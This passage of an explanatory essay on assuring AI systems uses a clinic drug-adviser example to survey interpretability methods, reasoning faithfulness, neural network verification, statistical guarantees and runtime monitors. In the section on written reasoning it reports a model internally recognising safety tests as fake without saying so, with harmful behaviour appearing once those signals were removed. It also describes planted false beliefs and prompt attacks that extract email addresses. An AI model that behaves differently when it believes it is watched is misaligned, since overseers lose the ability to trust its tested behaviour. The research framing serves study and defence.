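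Researchers still dispute whether these methods give the model one fact that works both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models answer reverse questions correctly only if training has explicitly required them to predict the first name, A. Its measurements inside the models fit two separate entries, one for each direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a shared entry, in which the same weights store the association between two words and information about word order only directs the model to it. The two studies looked at different training methods, so both could be right. A tester who has checked the classes of all 2,000 drugs in one direction should therefore also check the other.

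### Two steps without writing anything down

Ann's case takes two steps. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and she is allergic to penicillins. A model that answers correctly may have combined these facts, or it may have memorised the warning against amoxicillin for people with a penicillin allergy from thousands of drug leaflets. The difference would show when the clinic stocked a new drug. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) states the problem in general terms. A two-step question asks for r₂(r₁(e)), where e is the starting point, r₁(e) is the "bridge" and r₂ leads from the bridge to the answer. It is unclear whether models take the two steps internally or store the combined relation as a single fact.

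Models trained for research do surprisingly badly on such questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years, says which other people were born in the same years, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and none of the models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably did better. The transformer, the standard design, reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

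A model can fail a two-step question even when it knows both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models answered both single questions correctly but failed on the combination. Often the model had retrieved the right bridge, but the later part of the network did not use it. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports the same failure on artificial data, using a network designed to pass the bridge back to its own input for a second round of processing. Two of its three variants learned to answer almost every two-step question about unfamiliar bridges, as long as training scored only the answers. When training scored every token, as it does for real language models, accuracy rose and then fell. The decline occurred in the second step, while the model still recalled both facts.

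Commercial models are much better at this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers nearly all of a set of simple two-step questions without writing out any steps. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-27B, an openly available model, was highly accurate on puzzles that list pairs of items linked through an unstated third item, although it needed about 20 examples. A correct answer doesn't show which way the model reached it, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

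### Reading the representation

The adviser's language had no word for the severity of an allergy, and anyone could see this by reading the knowledge base. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether its activations differ between Ann's rash and Ben's near-fatal reaction, and whether the difference affects its advice.

A probe is the easiest way to check what information a model's activations contain. A researcher collects activations from many patient records, labels each record "mild" or "severe", and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier works on new records, the activations contain information about severity. But the model may never use that information, just as a clinic's database may have a severity column that no rule uses. A probe also tests only for properties the researcher thought to label.

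Sparse autoencoders avoid the second problem because nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. They learn to rebuild each activation from a small number of patterns, called features, chosen from a very large dictionary. Training the dictionary takes a lot of computation, however, and somebody then has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature called "severe allergy" may respond to something broader, such as any mention of a hospital, and those texts may not reveal this. Other methods describe an activation in whole sentences, but they can include things that are not in the activation.

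*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces a different method called the Jacobian lens. The lens is meant to show which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If h is an activation partway through the network and h′ is one at the end, the derivative ∂h′/∂h measures how a small change in h affects h′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this derivative over a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each depth. Multiplying an activation by the matrix for its depth, and then by the weights that normally turn the model's last activation into words, produces a ranked list of words.

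When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens detects "spider" in the middle of the network, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the part of the activation that stands for "spider" with the part for "ant" and left the rest alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new bridge 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The results are good evidence that the models often take two steps.

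The model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, the main language and the continent in the model's answers, much as replacing one value in the adviser changes every conclusion that depends on it. In a larger test of 16 relations, though, this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with the swap at double strength. It usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present.

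Gurnee and colleagues report that the word patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and that the lens has trouble with concepts that take more than one token to name. They also report that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they are related. For example, a pharmacist could not tell which patient had which reaction from a list containing "Ann", "Ben", "rash" and "severe".

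Some processing also bypasses these patterns. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named a French author after reading a Spanish passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information that the passage was in Spanish must have reached the output by another route. So the model may still be using a concept that doesn't affect its answer through the lens.

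| Method | What it can show about severity | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about it | Whether the model uses the information |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature is active when records mention it | Whether the feature's name is right, and whether the model uses it |
| Swap | Changing its representation changes the advice in the cases tested | Other cases and other routes through the network |
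| Exhaustive description | The model never ignores it | Nothing, if the description is complete and correct |

The adviser's minimum requirement covers every patient and every drug, so it needs something like the method in the last row. The other three methods can't establish a claim that broad and are more useful for finding faults. A single failed swap or missing distinction can show that the model lacks something it needs, or at least show where to test it. Researchers have proved exhaustive claims about internal workings only for very small networks, which raises separate questions about formal proof.

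### Written reasoning as a substitute for inference rules

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In Ann's case, a model might write that amoxicillin is a penicillin, that she is allergic to penicillins, and that she should not take it. This looks much like the certificate that an inference engine can produce with an answer, and a pharmacist can use it in the same way. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, the answer is correct, even if the model arrived at it some other way.

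That use is limited because the text covers only one answer and gives no assurance about the next patient. Ordinary language also makes it easy to leave out a premise. A certificate for "safe" must show that no warning applies, but a fluent paragraph about why doxycycline suits Ann may not show this.

People usually want written reasoning to show how the model reached its answer, so that they can predict what it will do next time. Reasoning that does this is called faithful. Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence for faithfulness. They removed the strongest word patterns from Sonnet 4.5's activations while it solved school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer at once. They conclude that the model used the written steps in place of work it would otherwise have had to do internally.

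But the model can also reason without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" inside the network, while the output contained only the sentence. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared internally when nothing in the output mentioned that the model had recognised a test. Removing those patterns sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before, so someone reading only the output would have missed something that affected what the model did.

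Written reasoning is therefore most informative where the model can't reach the answer without it, as may be the case for a long dosage calculation. A current model can answer Ann's question at once, so its explanation might play no part in the answer. A tester can check this by changing a step in the reasoning. If the tester changes a step to "amoxicillin is a tetracycline" and the model still concludes that Ann must avoid it because of her penicillin allergy, the conclusion did not come from that step.

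Faithful reasoning can also start from a false premise. When Slocum and colleagues told their retrained model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, it still affirmed most of the implanted claims. In debates, it often defended them with details from the invented documents. Every step of such an argument may be valid and reflect the model's real reasons, but the conclusion is still wrong. This is a fault of accuracy, and evidence against the conclusion has to come from outside the model, as it did for the adviser.

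### Questions without parts

One view is that the layers still serve as questions to ask about a learned model. Newell's observer, who ascribes knowledge to a system in order to predict its behaviour, can do so for a language model even though the model contains no list of facts. The experiments also show that a model can do well on one question and badly on another. Zhang and Chen's model recalled both facts accurately but failed to combine them, which is a fault of inference. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word patterns from Sonnet 4.5, it answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

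The opposing view is that talk of layers misleads people because a learned model has no such parts. The same removal experiment partly supports this view, since it also badly damaged the model's ability to recall trivia without a list of choices. The boundary it found therefore does not separate knowledge from inference. Editing one fact disturbs others, and a model may store the two directions of a fact separately. A model that uses a law of gravity in one setting and rejects it in another also has no definite set of beliefs for a pharmacist or physicist to approve.

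Which view is right matters for the argument that joined the adviser's five premises. The premises about accuracy and inference both refer to K, the knowledge base. Nobody can write down K for a language model, so nobody can establish either premise separately. Estimated error rates for the layers also don't add up to a bound on wrong answers unless the tester can show that every wrong answer involves one of the faults the tests measure.

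The first view is the better guide to testing. A clinic could ask the model for the class of each of its 2,000 drugs, then for the drugs in each class, and then for advice about invented patients with each allergy. If the classes are right and the advice is wrong, having the model write out its steps may help. That won't help if the classes are wrong, and the clinic should instead put a checked drug list in the prompt. When the adviser's pharmacist corrected one entry, the proof of the engine still held, but after anyone retrains the language model, even to correct a single drug, the clinic has to run all three sets of tests again.

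## Proving properties of a trained network directly

One way round the lack of a written knowledge base is to ignore accuracy and inference as separate layers and treat the trained network as a function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A developer can then try to prove a statement of this form about it:

- For every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P.

Suppose a network scores how safe a drug is for a patient. X could be the set of all records that include a penicillin allergy, and P could be the property that amoxicillin scores below 0.5. A successful proof holds whether the network combined two facts or memorised a drug leaflet. The clinic still has to show that the record describes the right patient, that P is what doctors need, and that the running program computes f.

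### A bound worked by hand

A very small network shows what such a proof involves. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it has two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is common in neural networks. A unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise.

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. Random tests will never find a violation, but they cover only some of infinitely many inputs. Interval arithmetic covers all of them by tracking the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove y ≤ 1.5. The calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, although h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which makes h₂ = 0.

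Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y ≤ 1 for every input.

Larger networks can have too many cases to check. A unit is undecided if it is active for some inputs in X and inactive for others. With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which is about a million for 20 units and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Many combinations may be impossible, such as h₁ and h₂ both being active, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

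### Exact solvers, bounds and branching

An exact solver turns the network into a set of inequalities. Suppose the input z of an undecided unit lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The solver introduces a variable a that can be only 0 or 1, and requires:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, these inequalities force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The solver then searches for values that satisfy all the inequalities but violate the property. If none exist, the property is true. The search always ends, but it may take exponentially long.

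Bound propagation is much faster. It replaces each undecided unit with straight lines that enclose it. The upper line gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. Linear bounds do better than intervals here because they record how each unit depends on the inputs. In a deep network, however, the gaps between the lines and the true function accumulate across network layers, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything.

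The best current tools combine bounds with splitting, a method known as branch and bound. The tool computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits on one undecided unit, or divides the range of an input, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It drops the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. Most tools also search for a counterexample, since a single one disproves the property.

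No method is likely to be fast on every network, because a network can encode a hard logic problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes test networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Part of each network evaluates the formula, and the rest detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that violates the property is equivalent to finding values that make the formula true. Four tools solved all 100 tests, but a tool that was fast on every such network would also be fast on every such formula, which computer scientists strongly doubt is possible.

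### The 2026 verifier competition

The competition compares tools on a shared set of problems. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

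| Networks | Weights | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label stays the same when pixels change slightly | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
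| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same when pixels change slightly | 123 of 200 |

The aircraft networks show how much verification tools have improved. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the problems took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

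The size of a network does not by itself determine how hard it is to prove things about it. The winner solved every problem about a network with 138 million weights but only 61.5% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. Transformers, the design used in most language models, multiply varying quantities together and contain other operations that are hard to enclose tightly between straight lines. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is hard to check because the people who set the problems had removed those with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score.

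Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of them. For another network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

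Verifiers have bugs too. The winner had one answer marked as incorrect, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. Many verifiers also model the network using real numbers, while the network itself runs on rounded ones, so a proof that leaves almost no margin may not hold for the running program. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every positive answer, which a separate program could check in the same way as an inference engine's certificate.

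### Transformers and language models

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger openly available language models, has 70 billion weights, about 500 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 900,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers.

Text also makes the set of inputs harder to handle. A verifier can cover every small change to a photograph with a range of values for each pixel, but words do not vary continuously. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A practical proof needs a structured set of texts, such as all sentences that fit a particular grammar.

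*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids this by making small changes to the numbers that encode a text. It reports next-token verification for the whole of GPT-2 (124 million weights). At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples with a safety multiplier of 2, and 54% with a multiplier of 1.5. Tests found no incorrect certificates at a multiplier of 2, but a multiplier chosen by testing gives weaker assurance than a proof. The certificates also don't cover paraphrases, because rewording a question can move the numbers much further than 0.002.

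*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gets results for much larger models by analysing one prompt at a time. It bounds the probability that the model's response to the prompt is acceptable. The method builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished one, and a separate checker labels each finished response as acceptable or unacceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have total probability A and the unacceptable ones B, the probability of an acceptable response lies between A and 1 − B.

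Suppose a doctor asks whether Ann can take amoxicillin. The method finds acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.90 and unacceptable ones with 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 belongs to unfinished answers. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.90 and 0.94. These bounds are valid no matter when the search stops, and more searching only tightens them.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. The toxicity test gave each model 300 prompts designed to provoke offensive text. For Llama 3.3 70B, the method showed that the probability of an acceptable response was below 90% for 279 prompts and at least 90% for one, leaving 20 undecided. A method based on random sampling settled only 34 prompts with the same computing budget. Each prompt took about two minutes.

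These results apply to responses of at most 32 tokens, which is too short for most medical advice, and longer responses take more computation to verify. The results also cover only the prompts tested, so a proof about Ann's question would not apply to the same question with a spelling mistake.

### What is there to prove?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. A verifier determines whether the system has the property in that environment. This scheme is well suited to verifying robustness near one image, but not to verifying that a medical chatbot gives no harmful advice.

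| Input to the verifier | Robustness near one image | No harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| System | The network's weights | The weights, the sampling software and any tools the model can use |
| Environment | Every image whose pixel values differ from the original by at most ε | Everything people might type, and their medical circumstances |
| Property | The original label keeps the highest score | No answer would harm anyone who followed it |

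The whole middle column can be written as one mathematical condition. Let x be the original image, c its label and fⱼ the network's score for label j. The network is robust if f_c(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every other label j and every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i.

Nobody can yet do the same for the last column. Whether advice is harmful depends on the patient, the dose and what the patient does next. Wadhwa and colleagues write that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. In their toxicity test, they therefore counted a response as unacceptable if an existing classifier scored it 0.5 or higher. Their bounds are exact for what this classifier would flag, but it can be wrong about what is offensive.

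One set of problems in the verifier competition shows that a formal problem may capture only part of the original question. The networks are small sentence classifiers, one of them trained on medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the same label. The winner solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and some counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

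Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of its learned part. A rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down and doesn't mention the network. Engineers then have to work out what the network must do for the car to obey the rule.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues verify the neural-network controller of a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures its distance from the centre with an error of up to 0.25 metres. They prove in Agda, a proof assistant, that the car never leaves the road if its controller satisfies one condition and the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time. Let x be the current sensor reading, p the previous one and c the controller's output. The condition is that |c + 2x − p| < 1.25 whenever x and p are both within 3.25 metres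 of the centre. A separate neural-network verifier checks that the trained network satisfies this condition. They need the verifier as well as Agda because proof assistants alone have handled networks of only a few hundred units, while specialised verifiers can handle up to millions.

The program rescales readings in metres, which lie between −4 and 4, to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network. For the rescaled readings s and t, the condition becomes 2.75 < c + 16s − 8t < 5.25, and an engineer could easily miss a mistake in it. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two versions of the condition the embedding gap. Their tool, Vehicle, generates the network's version from the one in metres, so a specialist in cars can check the requirement in metres without knowing anything about neural networks.

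### Proofs built from an explanation

Researchers can sometimes shorten a proof about a network by finding out how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this on a small transformer that must output the largest of K input numbers. The transformer has one attention layer and no MLP. Each proof gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

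Suppose K = 4 and the numbers run from 1 to 100. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 100⁴ = 100 million inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. At the other extreme, an empty proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0.

An explanation of how the model works makes an intermediate approach possible. Suppose the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can then measure, for each pair of numbers, how much more attention the model gives to the larger, which takes about 5,000 comparisons. It assumes that the smaller numbers interfere with the answer as badly as those measurements allow. If the right answer still scores highest, the proof covers many inputs at once. It counts every input it does not cover as an error.

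A shorter proof usually gives a looser bound because it makes more of these worst-case assumptions. If the model is right 99% of the time, a short proof might show only that it is right at least 80% of the time. If the explanation behind a proof leaves out something important, the proof must make worst-case assumptions about it, so a tight bound from a short proof is good evidence that the explanation is accurate.

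The experiments gave preliminary support for the ideas that understanding shortens proofs and that tight bounds indicate a faithful explanation. They also revealed a serious obstacle. A trained network contains many small errors with no pattern that an explanation could describe. A proof has to assume that every one of them makes the result worse, and the resulting overestimate compounds as the calculation proceeds. A larger model would have many more places for it to build up. The paper suggests replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases, which would be less certain.

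Researchers often work out what a part of a network does by studying a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a method that aims to certify that the finding also holds for all inputs within a small distance of that input.

### Statistical guarantees

A developer who can't prove something about every input may still be able to bound how often the model fails. The simplest method is to test it on n independent cases that it has not seen in training. Suppose it fails on k of them. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate is at most:

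- k/n + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 100 failures in 10,000 cases, the bound is 1% + 1.2%, or 2.2%. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). It is "approximately" correct because some failures remain, and "probably" because one test set in twenty might be misleading.

PAC theory can also bound the failure rate using only the training data, but the bound then depends on how many models the training could have produced. If there are M possible models and the chosen one fits all n training examples, its failure rate is at most (ln M + ln 20)/n with 95% confidence. A network with 4,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 44,000, and bounding the failure rate at 5% would take almost 900,000 examples. With 70 billion weights, it would take about 15 trillion. More refined bounds are tighter, but testing on separate cases avoids the need to account for the number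 of possible models.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about each answer by allowing the model to output more than one possibility. Suppose a model takes a description of a drug and assigns a probability to each class. A clinic takes 999 descriptions whose correct class it knows and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that class. It then finds the 900th smallest score. For a new drug, it lists every class whose score is no higher than this value. The list will include the correct class at least 90% of the time.

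If the new drug comes from the same population as the other 999, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This proof holds for a model of any size because it doesn't depend on the weights. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer and less useful. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV, a competition tool, uses conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

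Both kinds of guarantee stop applying when the inputs change. Suppose a model gives wrong advice for 1% of patients on common drugs and 40% of patients on rare ones. In a clinic where 5% of patients take rare drugs, it is wrong for about 3% of patients. In a specialist hospital where half do, it is wrong for 20.5%. The original bound was correct, but only for patients drawn from the first clinic.

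An attacker can cause the same change deliberately by sending only the inputs on which the model fails. Wadhwa and colleagues try to allow for attackers by sampling prompts that already contain hostile instructions. In a test of whether models reveal email addresses from a leaked collection, they found with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of these prompts had a more than 10% chance of making it output such an address. This is strong evidence of a weakness, but a low percentage would not have shown that the models were safe, since an attacker could invent instructions unlike any in the sample.

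### Is formal verification overrated for AI?

Speaking only for himself in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that researchers have claimed too much for proofs about AI. He wants formal verification to be one of several approaches to safety. He has maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs against stated properties.

He argues that reasoning about model weights is intractable. Even a small language model with a few billion weights is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle, and a proof that treats its rounded numbers as real numbers may be irrelevant to the running program. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million weights, which supports his point about size. Wadhwa and colleagues disagree and describe sound verification of language models as "both possible and practical". Their bounds hold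 for a model with 70 billion weights, but only for the prompts tested, so they do not answer his objection to proofs about everything a model might do.

Supporters of verification also give a more modest answer, which is to verify a smaller network that does a critical job. The designers of the sentence-classification problems suggest that a verified classifier could screen what reaches a larger model. The aircraft networks are small enough to verify completely against their stated rules. Some tools can also allow for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say its results account for rounding errors when the tool runs on an ordinary processor.

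Hatfield-Dodds also objects to proofs that a system is safe relative to a mathematical description of the world. Someone must still show that the description is accurate, and he would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. His example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA-synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says biologists do not know enough about the human body to write the necessary description.

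This objection is strong against the DNA proposal but weaker where engineers understand the surroundings well. The proof about the car in the cross-wind depends on stated limits on the wind and the sensor, and engineers can measure both. Seshia and colleagues accept that it may be impossible even to list everything that matters in city traffic. They propose that the system identify the assumptions on which its safety depends and check them as it runs. Studying threats directly also relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal description at least lets others inspect those beliefs.

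Finally, he argues against the idea that people should use AI to write verified software instead of building general AI systems. He likes verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks a restriction to tools would not last, because anyone could repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and have a robot carry it out. He agrees that verified software is worth having wherever it performs well enough. But a proof about a program cannot show that companies would give up more capable systems for it, so supporters would need a separate argument for that.

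## Adding explicit models and checkers to a learned system

A clinic that likes the language model's answers can keep the model and use the old adviser to check it. If the model recommends amoxicillin for Ann, the adviser, which is much easier to assure, can check the recommendation against its drug list and her allergies, and block it before the doctor sees it. Several other ways of adding explicit parts to a learned system leave the remaining risk in different layers.

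### A monitor and a simple backup

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple one that engineers fully understand. It works in three steps:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks that the system will stay inside a safety envelope, a set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm.
3. If the system might leave the envelope, switching code hands control to the simple controller.

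Kathleen Fisher told MIRI that engineers need to verify the monitor, the switching code and the basic system, but not the intelligent system. She thought existing technology was enough to verify these smaller pieces.

For example, a neural network might steer a robot that carries medicines along a hospital corridor. The robot cannot exceed 2 metres per second, and it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. Stopping from top speed takes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres, and the robot travels at most 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor applies the brakes whenever the distance is below 2.2 metres.

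If the distance is at least 2.2 metres at one check, it is at least 2 metres at the next, which still leaves room to stop. So a robot that starts at least 2.2 metres from every obstacle never hits a stationary one, whatever the network does. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

Most of the remaining risk is in the mapping layer. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too high, the robot may brake too late. Engineers who know the largest possible error can allow for it by raising the threshold to 2.5 metres. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the stated braking rate is false, which is a failure of accuracy. The description also has a failure of representation because it leaves out moving obstacles, so the proof does not cover a nurse who walks towards the robot.

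Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no AI or machine learning, and "unassuredly guarded" if they do. A guard that needs a neural network to find pedestrians has the same perception problems as the self-driving car it protects. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layering guards. The first guard may use machine learning, a simpler guard monitors the first, and the last is conventional software that engineers can assure in the usual way.

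Layers can interfere with each other. If the network steers the robot close to walls, the monitor will keep stopping it, so the network has to learn to avoid routes that are safe but would trigger the brakes. Stopping can also do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents reported by the City of San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a robot that halts in front of a resuscitation team would also be in the way. They also mention the opposite view, that a last-second guard doesn't need information about how a danger arose, because the only useful responses are braking and swerving.

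The same checks can give early warnings. Suppose the critical claim is that a car never hits pedestrians, and a lesser claim is that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often gets closer than that, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument is probably wrong. Engineers call these measurements safety performance indicators. They are especially valuable for the mapping layer, where evidence goes out of date.

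### Translating a question into logic

A language model can also leave the reasoning to a solver. The doctor asks whether Ann, who reacts badly to penicillin, can take amoxicillin. The model translates this into the fact allergic(Ann, penicillin) and the query unsafe(amoxicillin, Ann). The adviser's engine answers the query using its drug list and rule, and the language model puts the result into a sentence.

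The facts, the rule and the derivation are now explicit, and a small checker can use a certificate to confirm the derivation. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the check guarantees only that the deduction is valid. The premises may still be unvalidated, and the solver may run out of time.

The weak point is the translation, which belongs to the mapping layer. If the doctor writes that Ann's mother is allergic to penicillin and the model records the allergy as Ann's, the solver will correctly derive a false warning. If the model drops a real allergy, the solver will correctly report that it found none. Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Every patient on the ward reacted to a drug" has two readings:

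- There is one drug that every patient reacted to.
- For every patient, there is some drug that the patient reacted to.

Removing one drug from the ward would prevent the same reactions in future under the first reading, but might help only one patient under the second. The solver processes either formula exactly, but it cannot detect that the doctor meant the other one.

How often models mistranslate depends on the subject and the formal language. In Bursuc and colleagues' study of program specifications, 15% of translations were poor. The rate for a doctor's questions could be much higher or lower. A perfect solver reduces the inference entry in the error budget to 0, but the translation error rate adds to the mapping entry. If that rate were 5%, the bound on wrong answers could not be below 5%.

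A solver can help find translation errors. The clinic can ask for two translations and have the solver check whether they are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the solver can often produce a case that fits one and not the other, and the doctor can say which translation is right. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications differ. The method misses any misunderstanding that both translations share. The clinic could avoid translation by having the doctor pick the patient and the drug from two lists, but that would turn the system back into the original adviser.

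### Writing a knowledge base into a network

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. One branch encodes a knowledge base in a network's weights, which requires a definition of when a network encodes that knowledge correctly. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives a definition that covers many existing methods.

Let L be a knowledge base and S(L) the set of all assignments of true and false that make every statement in L true. Let N be a network. The definition needs an encoding function i, which gives the set of assignments that each state of the network stands for. S(N) combines these sets, by union or intersection, over all the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to. Then:

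- N is a neural model of L if S(N) is not empty and every assignment in S(N) is also in S(L).
- N is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, L implies a statement exactly when that statement is true in every assignment in S(N).

The first condition means that the network always ends up in agreement with the knowledge base. The second means that the network has the same consequences as the knowledge base.

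Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate this with a network of four units, which can represent the tablet that combines a penicillin with a tetracycline. A stands for "Ann is allergic to penicillin", B for "Ann is allergic to tetracycline" and C for "warn the doctor". The knowledge base contains the fact A and the rules "C if A" and "C if B". The fourth unit, h, is hidden and has no meaning of its own. At each step, every unit becomes 1 if its input is at least 0, and otherwise becomes 0:

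- The input to A is always 1.
- The input to B is always −1.
- The input to h is A + B − 1.
- The input to C is h − 1.

| Step | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network settles into the same final state from any starting state. In that final state, A and C are true and B is false. This satisfies the fact and both rules, so the network is a neural model of the knowledge base.

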